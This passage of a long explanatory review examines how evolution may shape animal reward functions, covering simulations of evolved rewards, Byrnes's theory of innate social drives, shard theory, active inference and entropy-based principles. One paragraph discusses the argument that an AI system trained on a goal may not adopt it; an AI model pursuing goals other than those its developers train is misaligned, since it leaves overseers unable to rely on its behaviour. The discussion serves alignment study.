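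They also conclude that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards. Sex is the most directly related to reproductive success, eating less so, and childhood play the least, but all three only predict it. On this view, selection made play and exploration rewarding for the same reason as food, and they seem different only because their benefits come later and less directly.

These experiments show how a reward for play or exploration can raise fitness, but not that such rewards evolved this way in animals. The outer search was a computer program that tried out candidate reward functions, with no genes, mutation or inheritance. Singh and colleagues also chose what a reward function could depend on. If they had left out the state of the boxes, the search could not have produced a reward for opening them. They also adjusted how quickly the boxes closed so that running between them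 would be worthwhile. And they could give the reward function a variable for "half-open box", whereas genes would have to specify a half-open box in a brain that has not yet learned what a box is.

### Populations that evolve and learn

By 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman had built a simulation with births, deaths and inheritance. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes how it worked. Agents moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. They died if they ran out of energy or a predator caught them, and they could reproduce once they had stored enough energy. Selection happened because some agents left more offspring than others, without anyone defining a fitness score.

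Each agent inherited two neural networks. An evaluation network scored the agent's current situation, and an action network chose its next move. Learning changed the action network during the agent's life, but the evaluation network stayed fixed. The reinforcement signal was the change in the evaluation from one step to the next. If an agent's evaluation network gave 0.2 to a square far from food and 0.6 to one beside it, moving from the first to the second produced a signal of +0.4, and the agent became more likely to make such moves.

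The evaluation network therefore acted as an inherited reward function, although Singh, Lewis and Barto consider it closer to a secondary reward because it scores situations much as learned values do.

Ackley and Littman compared how long populations lasted before they died out. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, those with learning alone lasted almost as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from learning, and the comparison only modestly supports the idea that evolution improved the agents' inherited goals.

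Early in a simulation run, the genes that made being near food rewarding varied little across the population, as we would expect if agents with different versions of those genes tended to die. The genes for the action network's starting weights varied more, but later this pattern reversed. By then, agents inherited a tendency to approach food and no longer had to learn it, so the genes that made being near food rewarding could vary without doing much harm.

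This is an example of the Baldwin effect, in which learning keeps animals alive long enough for selection to produce an inborn version of what they learn. It suggests that an inherited reward matters most while there is still something to learn. Mitchell and Forrest cautioned that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

*Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) shows how learning can reduce reproduction when the reward function is badly chosen. Its simulated agents ate plants, some of them poisonous, and could mate if both agreed. Each parent gave a third of its energy to the child. When the reward was the energy gained or lost, mating usually had the most negative reward of any action. The agents learned to avoid it, and after 15,000 steps the population had almost disappeared.

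The researchers then replaced the energy cost of mating with a fixed reward, whatever the true cost, and the population now survived. Even a reward of zero was enough, because almost every other action except eating had a negative reward. This fits the idea that sex has to be rewarding in itself, since an animal that learned only from its own energy balance would give it up. But the researchers set the reward by hand, so the simulation is not evidence that selection would have produced it.

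Learning also had drawbacks. In this harsh world, populations that evolved without learning died out after about 1,000 steps. Those that also learned survived, but mainly by saving energy and often doing nothing, and they did not become good at avoiding poison. When the poison was weaker, populations could survive by evolution alone, and these became better at choosing food than the populations that also learned. Learning had kept poorly adapted agents alive, which weakened selection against them.

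### Rewards that change during a life

The reward functions in these simulations stay the same from birth to death. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) used the optimal reward framework to train more flexible ones. They replaced the exhaustive search with a calculation of how a small change in the reward function would affect the learner's lifetime success. The reward function was a neural network with a memory of the learner's whole life. Each new learner started with random behaviour, so only the reward function passed from one life to the next.

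In one task, the learner had 200 attempts to find a hidden goal that stayed in the same place throughout the learner's life. The reward function came to favour places the learner had not yet visited, but it stopped rewarding exploration once the learner had found the goal, because there was only one to find. By contrast, two standard hand-designed curiosity rewards kept drawing the learner away from the goal it had found.

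In another task, three objects had values that differed from life to life. Object B was always bad, object C was never bad, and object A could be either very good or very bad. The reward function steered learners away from B from the start, made them try both A and C, and then favoured whichever had turned out better. In one version of the task, the values of A and C swapped every 250 attempts. A few attempts before each swap, the reward function began to penalise the learner for choosing the object it currently favoured, which made the learner's behaviour less fixed and helped it adjust.

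Zheng and colleagues also compared inheriting a reward function with inheriting behaviour. When the learner stayed the same, the best method for passing on behaviour did better, because its learners performed well from the start. But when the researchers reversed the movement controls, so that "left" moved the learner right, the inherited behaviour did badly, while the inherited reward function could still train a new learner. The reward function also worked for learners that used a different learning algorithm. Natural selection may face a similar trade-off. An inborn reflex works at once, but a reward for reaching food can remain useful if the animal's legs change.

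The comparison with animals has a serious limit. The reward network's memory included the researchers' fitness score, which no animal receives, so the network could detect when the learner had succeeded. The network also did some of the learning itself, because it had to keep track of which objects the learner had tried. An animal's brain might do something similar, but then it would be harder to say where the inherited reward function ends and learning begins.

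Rewards may also change as an animal matures. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used evolutionary algorithms to look for the best order. The reward function combined the reward for completing a task with three extra signals, based on stages in human development:

- agency, which rewards any action that changes something, like a newborn discovering that it can affect the world
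- novelty, which rewards unfamiliar situations, like an older infant's curiosity
- reactivity, which rewards closeness to the goal, like an adolescent's strong response to rewards

The algorithms could change the weight of each signal during training. Four of them each searched for the schedule that worked best on two tasks that involved finding a key and unlocking a door. Novelty had the largest weight at the start in every case, so none of them reproduced the human order.

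| Reward schedule | Average score, first task | Average score, second task |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Four evolved schedules | 0.67 to 0.74 | 0.27 to 0.90 |
| Human order | 0 | 0 |
| Human order reversed | 0 | 0.63 |
| All three signals equal | 0 | 0 |

This is weak evidence about development. The evolved schedules helped a little on the first task, but on the second, three of the four did worse than the task reward alone. Each schedule had only ten training runs, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. On the second task, the search never improved on its first generation of random guesses. The human order scored zero, but so did equal weights, so the hand-made schedules may have failed because the extra signals outweighed the task reward. Unlike newborns, which have to learn to control their bodies, these agents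 could already move and turn.

### When the environment changes

The best reward function depends on *P*, the mix of environments in which selection took place. If the mix changes, a different reward function may become best, but animals are still born with the old one. In the boxes experiment, an agent with the reward function that was best for the original mix would keep opening boxes even if they never contained food again.

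For most of human history, people found sweetness mainly in fruit and honey, which supplied energy and were hard to get in large amounts. A reward for sweetness therefore led people to useful food without their needing to know about calories. Sugar is now cheap and plentiful, but its sweetness still produces a strong reward signal, even when eating more of it damages a person's health.

Selection could weaken this reward, but only slowly. Suppose half of a population inherits a strong taste for sugar and leaves 1% fewer offspring than the other half. In the simplest model of inheritance, the share with the strong taste takes about 220 generations to fall to 10%, which is about 5,500 years if a generation lasts 25 years. The real disadvantage may be smaller than 1%, because much of the harm from too much sugar comes after people have had their children.

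Reward can also stop matching fitness even when climate and food stay the same. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) point out that other animals are part of each animal's environment. As those animals evolve and learn, the behaviour that produces the most offspring changes, so selection is always adjusting reward functions to changing conditions. Genes also spread through relatives, since full siblings share half their genes on average. Even a reward for an animal's own offspring would therefore not match fitness exactly. In their simulation, Abrantes and colleagues avoid these problems by giving each agent a reward designed to track the survival and reproduction of its genes. They note that this is possible only because the reward comes from outside the agent.

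Sex was rewarding long before anyone understood conception, and the reward does not depend on whether a pregnancy follows. Contraception therefore lets people have the reward without the offspring that led selection to favour it.

But people who use contraception still have some of the motives that once served reproduction. Many people want children for their own sake and go to great lengths to care for them. People also limited family size long before modern contraception, and having fewer children can mean that more of them survive. The gap between what people find rewarding and what increases their reproductive success is clearest when people who could easily raise children choose to have none and do not help their relatives to have more. For them, other rewards, such as comfort, friendship or interesting work, outweigh the ones that lead to children.

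Writers on AI safety disagree about what this gap implies for AI systems. Some argue that natural selection favoured reproduction for millions of years and still produced people who do not aim at it, so training an AI system to pursue a goal may also fail to give it that goal. Others reply that selection only set up the brain's reward circuitry and learning rules, and each brain then learned from its own reward signals. On their view, training an AI system is more like a person's learning within one lifetime. They add that each person's brain today has learned in the modern world from birth, so it is not an ancient brain placed in a new world. The optimal reward framework supports this description of selection, and it shows that reward and fitness can differ even when selection has worked as well as possible. That weakens the first argument, but it does not show that a system trained directly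 on a goal will adopt it, because a learner may not aim at its own reward signal either.

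## How innate signals attach to learned concepts

Genes cannot simply define what is rewarding, as the designers of the simulated agents could. They can easily make sweetness rewarding because receptors on the tongue detect it. But people also care a great deal about friendship, status and shame, and no sense organ detects a friend's respect.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that he is stupid. The remark stings, but to understand it he needs concepts of Rita, politics and conversation, which his brain learned from experience. Genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent Rita, so they cannot connect those neurons to an unpleasant reward signal.

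Learning alone does not explain the connection, because learning needs a reward or error signal, and some part of the brain has to produce that signal at the right moments. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, borrowing the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for how abstract symbols come to refer to things in the world. Byrnes's fullest attempt to solve it is *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).

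### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a region learns from scratch. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It produces nothing useful at first and improves only through experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes largely fix its circuits, which produce innate reactions and send rewards and other teaching signals to the learning subsystem. On this view, the steering subsystem contains most of an animal's reward function.

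Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status mainly because their steering subsystems reward different things. Similarly, the same learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for.

Byrnes argues that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. His division resembles the discredited "lizard brain" idea, but he rejects its claim that a newer, rational brain evolved on top of a primitive one.

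Each subsystem processes sensory input separately. Mice run away from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. A mouse's visual cortex might learn to recognise such shapes, but genes can't specify which of its cells will do so. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, detects the shapes with innate circuitry, so genes can connect that circuitry directly to the circuit for running away. Detectors like this are crude. One for spiders might react to a centipede and miss a spider that keeps still, and no detector of this kind could recognise Rita's insult.

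### Learning to predict a reaction

Byrnes's link between the two subsystems is a set of learned predictors, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, which Byrnes also calls Thought Assessors. Each predictor receives input from many neurons in the cortex and learns to predict one signal in the steering subsystem, such as the one for goosebumps or crying. In its simplest form, the learning could follow the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with an innate signal in place of the reward:

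Δ*w* = η × (innate signal − prediction) × *x*

Here *x* is the activity of a neuron in the cortex, *w* is the weight of its connection to the predictor, and the prediction is the sum of *w* × *x* over all the inputs.

Suppose a child's innate spider detector triggers a fear signal of 1 whenever a large spider runs past, and the learning rate is 0.2. If the only active input is a neuron that has learned to represent spiders, its weight is 0.2 after the first spider and 0.67 after the fifth. A neuron that represents the kitchen would also gain weight if the spiders appeared there, but it would lose it again over the many times the child was in the kitchen and no spider appeared.

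Someone then tells the child there is a spider behind the chair. The innate detector cannot respond to words, but the word "spider" activates the same neuron in the cortex. The predictor's output rises to 0.67, which may be enough for the steering subsystem to start the fear reaction. Genes only had to provide the detector, the predictor and a connection from the predictor back to the steering subsystem, without specifying where the concept of a spider would form.

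This works only if the child is thinking about the spider at the right moment. A child who was daydreaming about a song when the spider appeared might learn to fear the song. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by first forcing attention onto the spider. It may also switch off the predictor's learning while a person is only imagining, so that daydreams do not overwrite what the predictor learned from real spiders. Byrnes does not know exactly which chemical signals would do this.

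Controlling when a predictor learns could also explain why goslings follow whatever suitable object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching. In Byrnes's sketch, an innate detector reacts to anything that looks roughly like a mother, and during those hours it trains a predictor on the object's exact appearance. The predictor then stops learning permanently, and its output helps determine how rewarding it is to stay close. The gosling usually becomes attached to its mother, but because the detector is crude, the gosling may follow a boot or a box instead. Byrnes offers this as an illustration and has not checked it closely against research on geese.

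An earlier computer model shows how one simple innate cue could lead to several learned concepts. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes it in an article for the magazine Asterisk that presents and largely supports Byrnes's theory. The model comes from *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, a 2012 paper by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, and works in stages:

1. An innate detector responds when one object makes another move.
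2. The system labels whatever caused the movement as a hand, and uses these examples to learn what hands look like.
3. An innate face detector draws attention to the eyes.
4. The system assumes that eyes tend to look towards hands, and so learns to judge where a person is looking.

Other researchers have suggested that an infant who can follow an adult's gaze can then learn to attend to the same things, which helps the infant imitate people and understand their minds. The model shows that genes would not need to describe a hand or a gaze, but it does not show that infants learn this way. Its innate cue also teaches the system only to recognise hands, whereas Byrnes needs a mechanism that makes people care about what they recognise.

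### Reacting to other people's feelings

A person can care about Rita's opinion only if their steering subsystem gets some information about what Rita feels. Byrnes suggests this information comes from an overlap between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others. Suppose a predictor for cringing has learned to respond to ten neurons that are active when someone punches you in the stomach, each with a weight of 0.1. If four of them are also active when you see someone else get punched, the predictor's output is 0.4, and the steering subsystem receives a weak version of the signal.

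Learning should eventually remove this effect. When you watch the other person without cringing, the error is −0.4, and the weights of the shared neurons fall. After enough of these experiences, the predictor would respond only to punches to your own stomach. Byrnes therefore has to assume that the steering subsystem can identify these moments and withhold the error. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the subsystem does this with a signal that indicates you are thinking about another person. At first, innate cues such as faces and voices trigger this signal, and a predictor later extends it to people who are absent. The signal also briefly cuts off attention to your own bodily feelings, so that any feeling at that moment can count as someone else's.

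Another person's sadness can make us sad or pleased. In a 2021 comment on Berg's *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (2021), Byrnes was unsure how genes could determine which. The later proposal is that our reaction depends on whether we like the person. We find it rewarding when people we like feel pleasure and when people we hate suffer. The same circuit makes it rewarding to be liked or admired, because someone we like is then feeling pleasure while thinking about us. This often happens during eye contact, when the other person is probably thinking about us.

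Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and learned predictors, somewhat less so about the control of attention, and least confident about these particular social circuits. That ordering seems right, because the explanation of Rita's insult depends on all of these parts working together.

### From tickling to jokes

Byrnes considers laughter an easier case than status. Many biologists think laughter began as a play signal, like a dog's play bow. Young animals that fight and chase each other for fun get practice for real danger, and a clear signal makes a mock fight less likely to turn into a real one. According to *Laughing, Tickling, and the Evolution of Speech and Self*, human laughter and the panting laugh of chimpanzees both come from the heavy breathing of physical play.

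In *A Theory of Laughter*, Byrnes proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem triggers laughter when it receives some evidence of danger and stronger evidence of safety. Danger here includes anything that raises the heart rate a little, such as surprise or embarrassment.

| Situation | Evidence of danger | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Tickling | An unexpected touch on a vulnerable place, such as the neck | The person doing it is a friend |
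| Conversation | Embarrassment, confusion or a broken taboo | Nobody is seriously worried |
| Joke | An alarming or confusing way to understand the story | A harmless way to understand it |

Tickling requires the least learning, because an unexpected touch startles us even without learned concepts. We cannot tickle ourselves for the same reason that our own voices do not startle us. If the tickling becomes too intense, the evidence of danger outweighs the evidence of safety, and we push the tickler's hand away.

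In conversation, the evidence of danger often depends on learned concepts. The steering subsystem cannot recognise an awkward remark, but a predictor can learn that such remarks usually lead to arousal. Most laughter in conversation has little to do with humour. When the psychologist Robert Provine's assistants listened to people talking in public, they judged only 10 to 20% of the comments just before a laugh to be even slightly funny, and a typical comment was "I'll see you guys later!"

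Jokes add a quick change of meaning. In one that Byrnes discusses, a hunter phones the emergency services because his friend has collapsed and seems dead. The operator tells him to make sure, and then hears a shot. For a moment, the person hearing the joke switches between two meanings of "make sure", one from emergencies and one from hunting. Thoughts can change several times a second, but arousal takes a second or two to fade, so the signals from both thoughts can reach the laughter circuit together.

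Some evidence suggests that this circuit lies below the cortex. Rats make high-pitched chirps when they play or when researchers tickle them, and rats without a cortex still play much as other rats do. *Exploration of the neural correlates of ticklish laughter* (2012) reports brain scans of people being tickled on the soles of their feet and compares them with earlier studies of humour. Laughter from tickling and laughter from humour involved some of the same areas below the cortex. This fits the idea that jokes reach an old play circuit through learned concepts. But tickling and jokes both produce laughter, so they would probably share some of these areas even if that idea were wrong.

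Marblestone writes that researchers studying tickled rats have found the circuits that detect when to laugh, but Byrnes thinks nobody has yet identified the neurons that combine the two kinds of evidence. Destroying the parvafox nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, reduced rats' laughter more than tenfold. Byrnes suspects that this area is mainly involved in defence, and that the damage may have spread to the real laughter circuit nearby.

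The theory is also easy to adjust. Byrnes originally included a third condition, evidence of being with other people, partly because Provine had found that people laughed 30 times less often when they were alone. Byrnes dropped it after a reader with autism said it did not fit their experience. Byrnes also admits that critics could fairly call the theory unfalsifiable, since "danger" and "safety" are only rough names for signals that nobody has specified. Researchers would need to measure those signals separately to test whether the theory can predict which situations make people laugh.

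### Evidence from mice, flies and birds

Marblestone draws on evidence from mice. If genes specify the steering subsystem in detail but give the cortex only a general learning method, the steering subsystem should need more types of cell. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This supports the theory only weakly, because these regions also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which could require many specialised cells even if none of them helped train the cortex.

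In the mouse hypothalamus, Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified circuits that make isolation unpleasant, motivate mice to seek company and increase their social contact when they meet again. David Anderson's laboratory found a circuit there that combines a mouse's internal drive with social contact to control mating. These results support Byrnes's claim that the steering subsystem contains innate social drives. They also help explain how company could be rewarding without a shortage of food, water or salt, which homeostatic theories had difficulty explaining. But mice can recognise each other by innate cues such as smell, so these results do not show how a drive becomes attached to a learned concept.

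Fruit flies provide evidence that a brain can have many teaching signals. They have about 20 types of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations. Byrnes considers the mushroom body a counterpart of the cortex, and notes that odour information also goes to a second region, the lateral horn. This is what we would expect if the steering subsystem needs its own access to the senses. The arrangement fits the proposal well, but it does not show that each compartment learns to predict a particular innate reaction.

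Byrnes suspects that dopamine also carries some of these teaching signals in mammals. If so, some dopamine signals that do not seem to be reward prediction errors could train predictors of other reactions. To test this, researchers would have to check whether a group of dopamine neurons signals errors in predicting one reaction, such as freezing, even when the reward stays the same.

Songbirds come closest to the original problem. A young bird memorises the song of an older tutor and then practises thousands of times, while its brain compares each attempt with the memory. Dopamine neurons signal whether a note is closer to or further from the tutor's song. Genes can't contain the tutor's particular song, so the bird's reward signal must depend on something it has learned. The signal also depends on the situation. When the bird sings to a potential mate instead of practising alone, the same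 circuits suppress the error signals, and the song stays as it is.

This is strong evidence that an innate system can calculate reward from a learned memory. Marblestone suggests that the bird does this with something like one of Byrnes's predictors, which learns to estimate how well a note matches the song. But songbirds have specialised brain areas for singing. If the memory always forms in one of these areas, genes could specify a connection from that area to the dopamine neurons, with no need to locate the right cells among all those in the cortex. A person's concept of Rita may not form in such a predictable place.

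None of these findings shows a predictor learning to connect a concept with an innate social reaction. Researchers could look for such a predictor by training an animal to recognise a particular companion while blocking a single innate signal, such as the one for affection. If Byrnes is right, the animal should learn to recognise the companion but not to respond with affection. For people, Byrnes suggests tracing the connections from an innate face detector to find the signal for thinking about another person. Marblestone expects a proper test of the theory to require large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years.

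In the conclusion of the same series, Byrnes says neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward but almost none that directly study what its reward function is. This claim seems too harsh for hunger, thirst and salt, which researchers have studied in detail, but it is fairer for admiration or friendship.

### How much can genes specify?

Shard theory, an account of how people and AI systems acquire values, starts from the same problem but puts more weight on learning. It describes a person's values as many separate desires that different situations activate. Quintin Pope, one of its main developers, said on the podcast AXRP that genes determine how the cortex is organised at birth, but that this organisation contains little information about behaviour. In Pope's view, most human thinking comes from learning to predict what the senses will report, and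 a smaller amount of reward learning directs it towards useful ends.

Shard theorists argue that genes cannot directly produce many human values and biases, such as the fear of death. Babies are born with a blink reflex because genes can build the whole circuit in advance. Children learn the concept of death years later, and it may form in different neurons in different people. Genes therefore cannot build a circuit that is active only when someone thinks about death, so the fear must develop from simpler rewards and experience.

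Critics from evolutionary psychology reply that genes do not need to locate anything in an adult brain. No gene contains a plan of a finished hand, yet thousands of genes interact during development and reliably produce one. If people who feared death left more descendants, selection could favour whatever genes led to that fear, however complicated the route. Shard theorists accept that selection can do this, but argue that the route has to pass through learning and that this limits how precisely genes can determine the result.

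Byrnes agrees with shard theorists that genes cannot connect a reaction directly to a learned concept, but he argues that the learned predictors connect them indirectly. Genes can therefore still produce quite specific motives, such as a desire for admiration. He acknowledges that if no such mechanism is possible, it would be reasonable to reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

Byrnes gives several reasons to suspect that an innate drive underlies the desire for admiration. Children want admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them no obvious benefit. Adults can care more about a film star's good opinion than that of an official who could actually help them. The desire seems to exist in every culture, but its strength varies a lot between people, and some psychopaths seem to lack it.

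These observations are suggestive, but simple rewards plus learning could explain most of them. Approval comes with food, comfort and attention from the first months of life, so any child could learn to value it as a secondary reward. This would explain why the desire is universal. A habit learned from parents could also extend to film stars. The variation is harder to interpret, because people may differ in how they learn as well as in which drives they inherit. A social reaction would be better evidence if it appeared before a child could have learned its benefits, or if it persisted when approval never led to anything else the child wanted.

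The two sides agree on much of the neuroscience, including that people learn the concept of death and that innate signals influence what they come to feel about it. It remains uncertain how many specific signals the brain needs. Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands, while others think a few general-purpose rewards could replace many of them.

Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but know much less about which training signals to use. If future AI systems learn continuously, as brains do, knowing how the steering subsystem makes people care about each other could help designers give those systems similar motives. Marblestone stresses that this is a long way off and might not work for a system much more intelligent than people. The idea also depends on Byrnes's view that large language models will not lead to general intelligence and that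 researchers will turn to more brain-like designs. If that view is wrong, Marblestone says, Byrnes's model has little relevance to AI safety.

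## Could simpler principles replace complex reward functions?

Byrnes expects the brain to need hundreds or thousands of innate signals, but other researchers try to explain most behaviour with a single formula. If they are right, natural selection did not have to produce separate rewards for food, play, company and everything else that animals seek.

"Simpler principles" can mean either short reward functions or principles that replace reward functions. A short reward function might measure only hunger, but in a complicated world an animal would still need many abilities to get the reward. Theories without a reward function derive behaviour from a principle such as acting so that expected sensations occur or keeping options open.

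### One simple reward in a complicated world

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. One of their examples is a squirrel whose only goal is to be less hungry. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember where they are, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Maximising this one reward would therefore require perception, movement, planning, memory and social intelligence.

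Silver and colleagues' best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and 0 at every earlier step. From these rewards it learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. The team even suggests that the choice of reward may matter little. For example, an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and start a company.

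But the pebble example also shows why the hypothesis does not remove the need for an animal's other rewards. The hypothesis concerns abilities, which many different rewards could produce. A pebble collector and a nut collector may both need a good memory, but they will spend their days differently. Silver and colleagues also allow for two levels of reward. Reproductive success could be the simple reward that drove evolution, while a different, inborn and possibly complex reward guides each animal's learning. This is compatible with the optimal reward framework, which Satinder Singh worked on as well as this paper.

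Learning from reward cannot explain what an animal must do before it has time to learn. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion, so Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge must be innate. They also do not guarantee that an agent will learn quickly enough. They count the body as part of the environment, so a squirrel's paws and nose do not make the agent or its reward more complex.

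A critic in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". This is partly fair, because one can describe any behaviour as maximising some reward. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this but say they are making a stronger claim, that abilities arise from rewards nobody designed to produce them. AlphaZero meets this standard because its reward was known in advance, but the squirrel example doesn't, since nobody has shown that hunger is the squirrel's only reward.

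### Staying within limits

Homeostasis is another candidate for a single goal. In Keramati and Gutkin's version, an animal acts only to keep its temperature, water and other bodily variables near their setpoints. This explains why water is more rewarding to a thirsty rat, but not where the setpoints come from. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that homeostatic theories leave this to evolution.

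Hamidi and Deacon also argue that many needs are limits to stay within, and that a single reward cannot always represent such limits. Suppose that each day a squirrel can either forage in the open, where it finds four nuts but has a 4% chance of being caught, or stay safe in its nest and find nothing. If its average daily risk must not exceed 2%, it should forage on half the days.

Suppose each nut adds 1 to the reward and each percentage point of risk subtracts *c*. A day of foraging is then worth 4 − 4*c* and a day in the nest is worth 0. The squirrel should forage every day if *c* is below 1 and never if *c* is above 1. If *c* is exactly 1, every plan is equally good, so no value of *c* makes foraging on half the days the single best plan.

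This argument builds on *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which specifies the conditions a goal must meet before a reward can represent it. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues, also objects to putting every goal into one number. However, a squirrel that takes more risks as it gets hungrier might also forage on about half the days, and a reward that depends on its energy could produce this behaviour. The example shows that a fixed penalty for risk cannot represent every possible goal, but it leaves open whether squirrels have a goal of this kind.

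Homeostasis is also less simple than it seems. It describes all of an animal's needs as deviations from a setpoint, but each need has its own setpoint, and the theory still doesn't easily explain play, sex and parenting.

### Making expectations come true

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposes that animals minimise free energy, a quantity that roughly measures how badly their sensations fit their expectations. An animal can reduce the mismatch by changing its beliefs or by acting. A cold mouse that expects to be warm, for example, can go back to its nest. In active inference, the part of the theory that deals with choosing actions, the animal's expectations include its preferences.

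Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, use a version in which the agent picks actions with low expected free energy. For the next step,

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

risk = average of [ln(predicted probability of a state) − ln(preferred probability of that state)]

Ambiguity is high when the agent's observations would reveal little about the world. The agent adds up these quantities over future steps, giving less weight to later ones.

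Suppose a mouse's preferred probabilities are 0.9 for being fed and 0.1 for being hungry. An action certain to lead to food has a risk of −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and one certain to lead to hunger has a risk of −ln 0.1, or 2.30. If both actions are equally ambiguous, the mouse chooses the one that leads to food.

A common objection, that these preferences are just a reward function under another name, is correct in this example. A mouse with a reward of −0.11 for being fed and −2.30 for being hungry would make the same choice, and one can turn any list of rewards for a finite set of states into preferred probabilities in the same way. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proved a similar equivalence for an active inference agent. If the outcome of every action is certain and the future is discounted,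 the agent behaves exactly like one that gets a reward of 1 for each step it is alive and 0 once it is dead.

Active inference and reward maximisation can differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the mouse prefers two nests equally, with a probability of 0.5 each. An action certain to lead to one nest has a risk of 0.69, while an action with an equal chance of leading to either has a risk of 0. Under active inference the mouse should choose the second action, whereas under reward maximisation it would be indifferent if the nests had equal rewards. It may also move to where it can see more clearly, because active inference favours reducing ambiguity. Active inference thus handles uncertainty differently, but what the animal wants still comes from its preferences.

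Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tested this on a simulated grid of 25 squares with food sources in two opposite corners. Food came and went at random, and the agent had to visit a source to find out whether it had food. The agent lost one unit of energy per step, gained 15 from a meal, could store up to 30 and died at zero. It strongly disfavoured having no energy and had no preference among other states. It settled near one food source, where it could eat and check on the food. When the researchers let it choose more randomly, it explored more but died sooner.

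### Keeping options open

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues remove even these preferences. Their maximum occupancy principle says that animals act to keep as many future actions and states open as possible. The value of a situation is

*V* = expected sum over future steps of γᵗ × [α × *H*(actions) + β × *H*(next states)]

Here *t* counts the steps, γ is the discount factor, and α and β are the weights on variety in actions and in states. *H* is entropy, a measure of variety. It is 0 if only one outcome is possible, and ln *n* if *n* outcomes are equally likely.

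Suppose an agent always has four safe moves, γ is 0.9, α is 1 and β is 0. It gains ln 4, or 1.39, at each step, so its future is worth 1.39/(1 − 0.9) = 13.9. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so its future is worth 0. The principle weights each action by e^(γV), where V is the value of the state the action leads to. If one of the four moves suddenly became fatal, the agent would choose it only about once in 800,000 times, even though it gets no reward for being alive.

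The agent seeks food because food lets it keep moving. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes this as a reversal of the usual view that curiosity helps animals find rewards, since here rewards help them keep exploring.

In one simulation, agents lived in four connected rooms with food in a corner of each. An agent following the principle stored energy and travelled through all the rooms, but went straight to food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one source, even though the researchers made some of its actions random. An agent that moved entirely at random soon starved.

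In another simulation, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. The mouse that followed the principle led the cat around an obstacle and then ran for the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. A simulated four-legged robot that followed the principle also walked, jumped and spun without any reward for moving.

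These agents are impressively lively, but Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared them with reward-seeking agents that had only one crude reward and some random actions. The researchers did not test a richer reward function, such as the one that made Singh and colleagues' simulated bird search for worms, so the results do not show that the principle does better than an evolved set of rewards.

The researchers also supplied the energy store, the ways to die and the list of possible actions. The list matters because a place with eight available moves offers ln 8 (2.08) at each step, compared with ln 4 (1.39) for a place with four. If a researcher split "dig" into ten slightly different actions, soft ground would become more attractive, though the animal had not changed. Measuring variety relative to a default set of choices removes this effect, but Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that the agent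 then behaves like a random walker.

Their example of altruism depends on similar choices. An agent could open a fence to let its pet roam. It left the fence open about half the time when only variety in its own actions counted, and almost always when variety in states counted equally. But the pet's position mattered only because the researchers had included it in the agent's state. The agent would do the same for any object that moved at random, whether or not this benefited the object.

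An animal also has to avoid starving to death without having experienced it. The grid agents could calculate in advance which actions would kill them, and the robot could fall over in training and start again. Hunger and pain could warn the animal, but those warnings have to evolve, and they would look much like primary rewards.

### Curiosity as a general rule

A theory of curiosity keeps the reward signal but does not need a list of rewarding things. In one version, the reward depends on how surprising an observation is:

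*r* = −ln(predicted probability of what happened)

This version has a well-known weakness. A screen showing random static is always hard to predict, so an agent that seeks surprise may never stop watching it. An alternative is to reward learning progress:

*r* = ln(probability under the updated model / probability under the old model)

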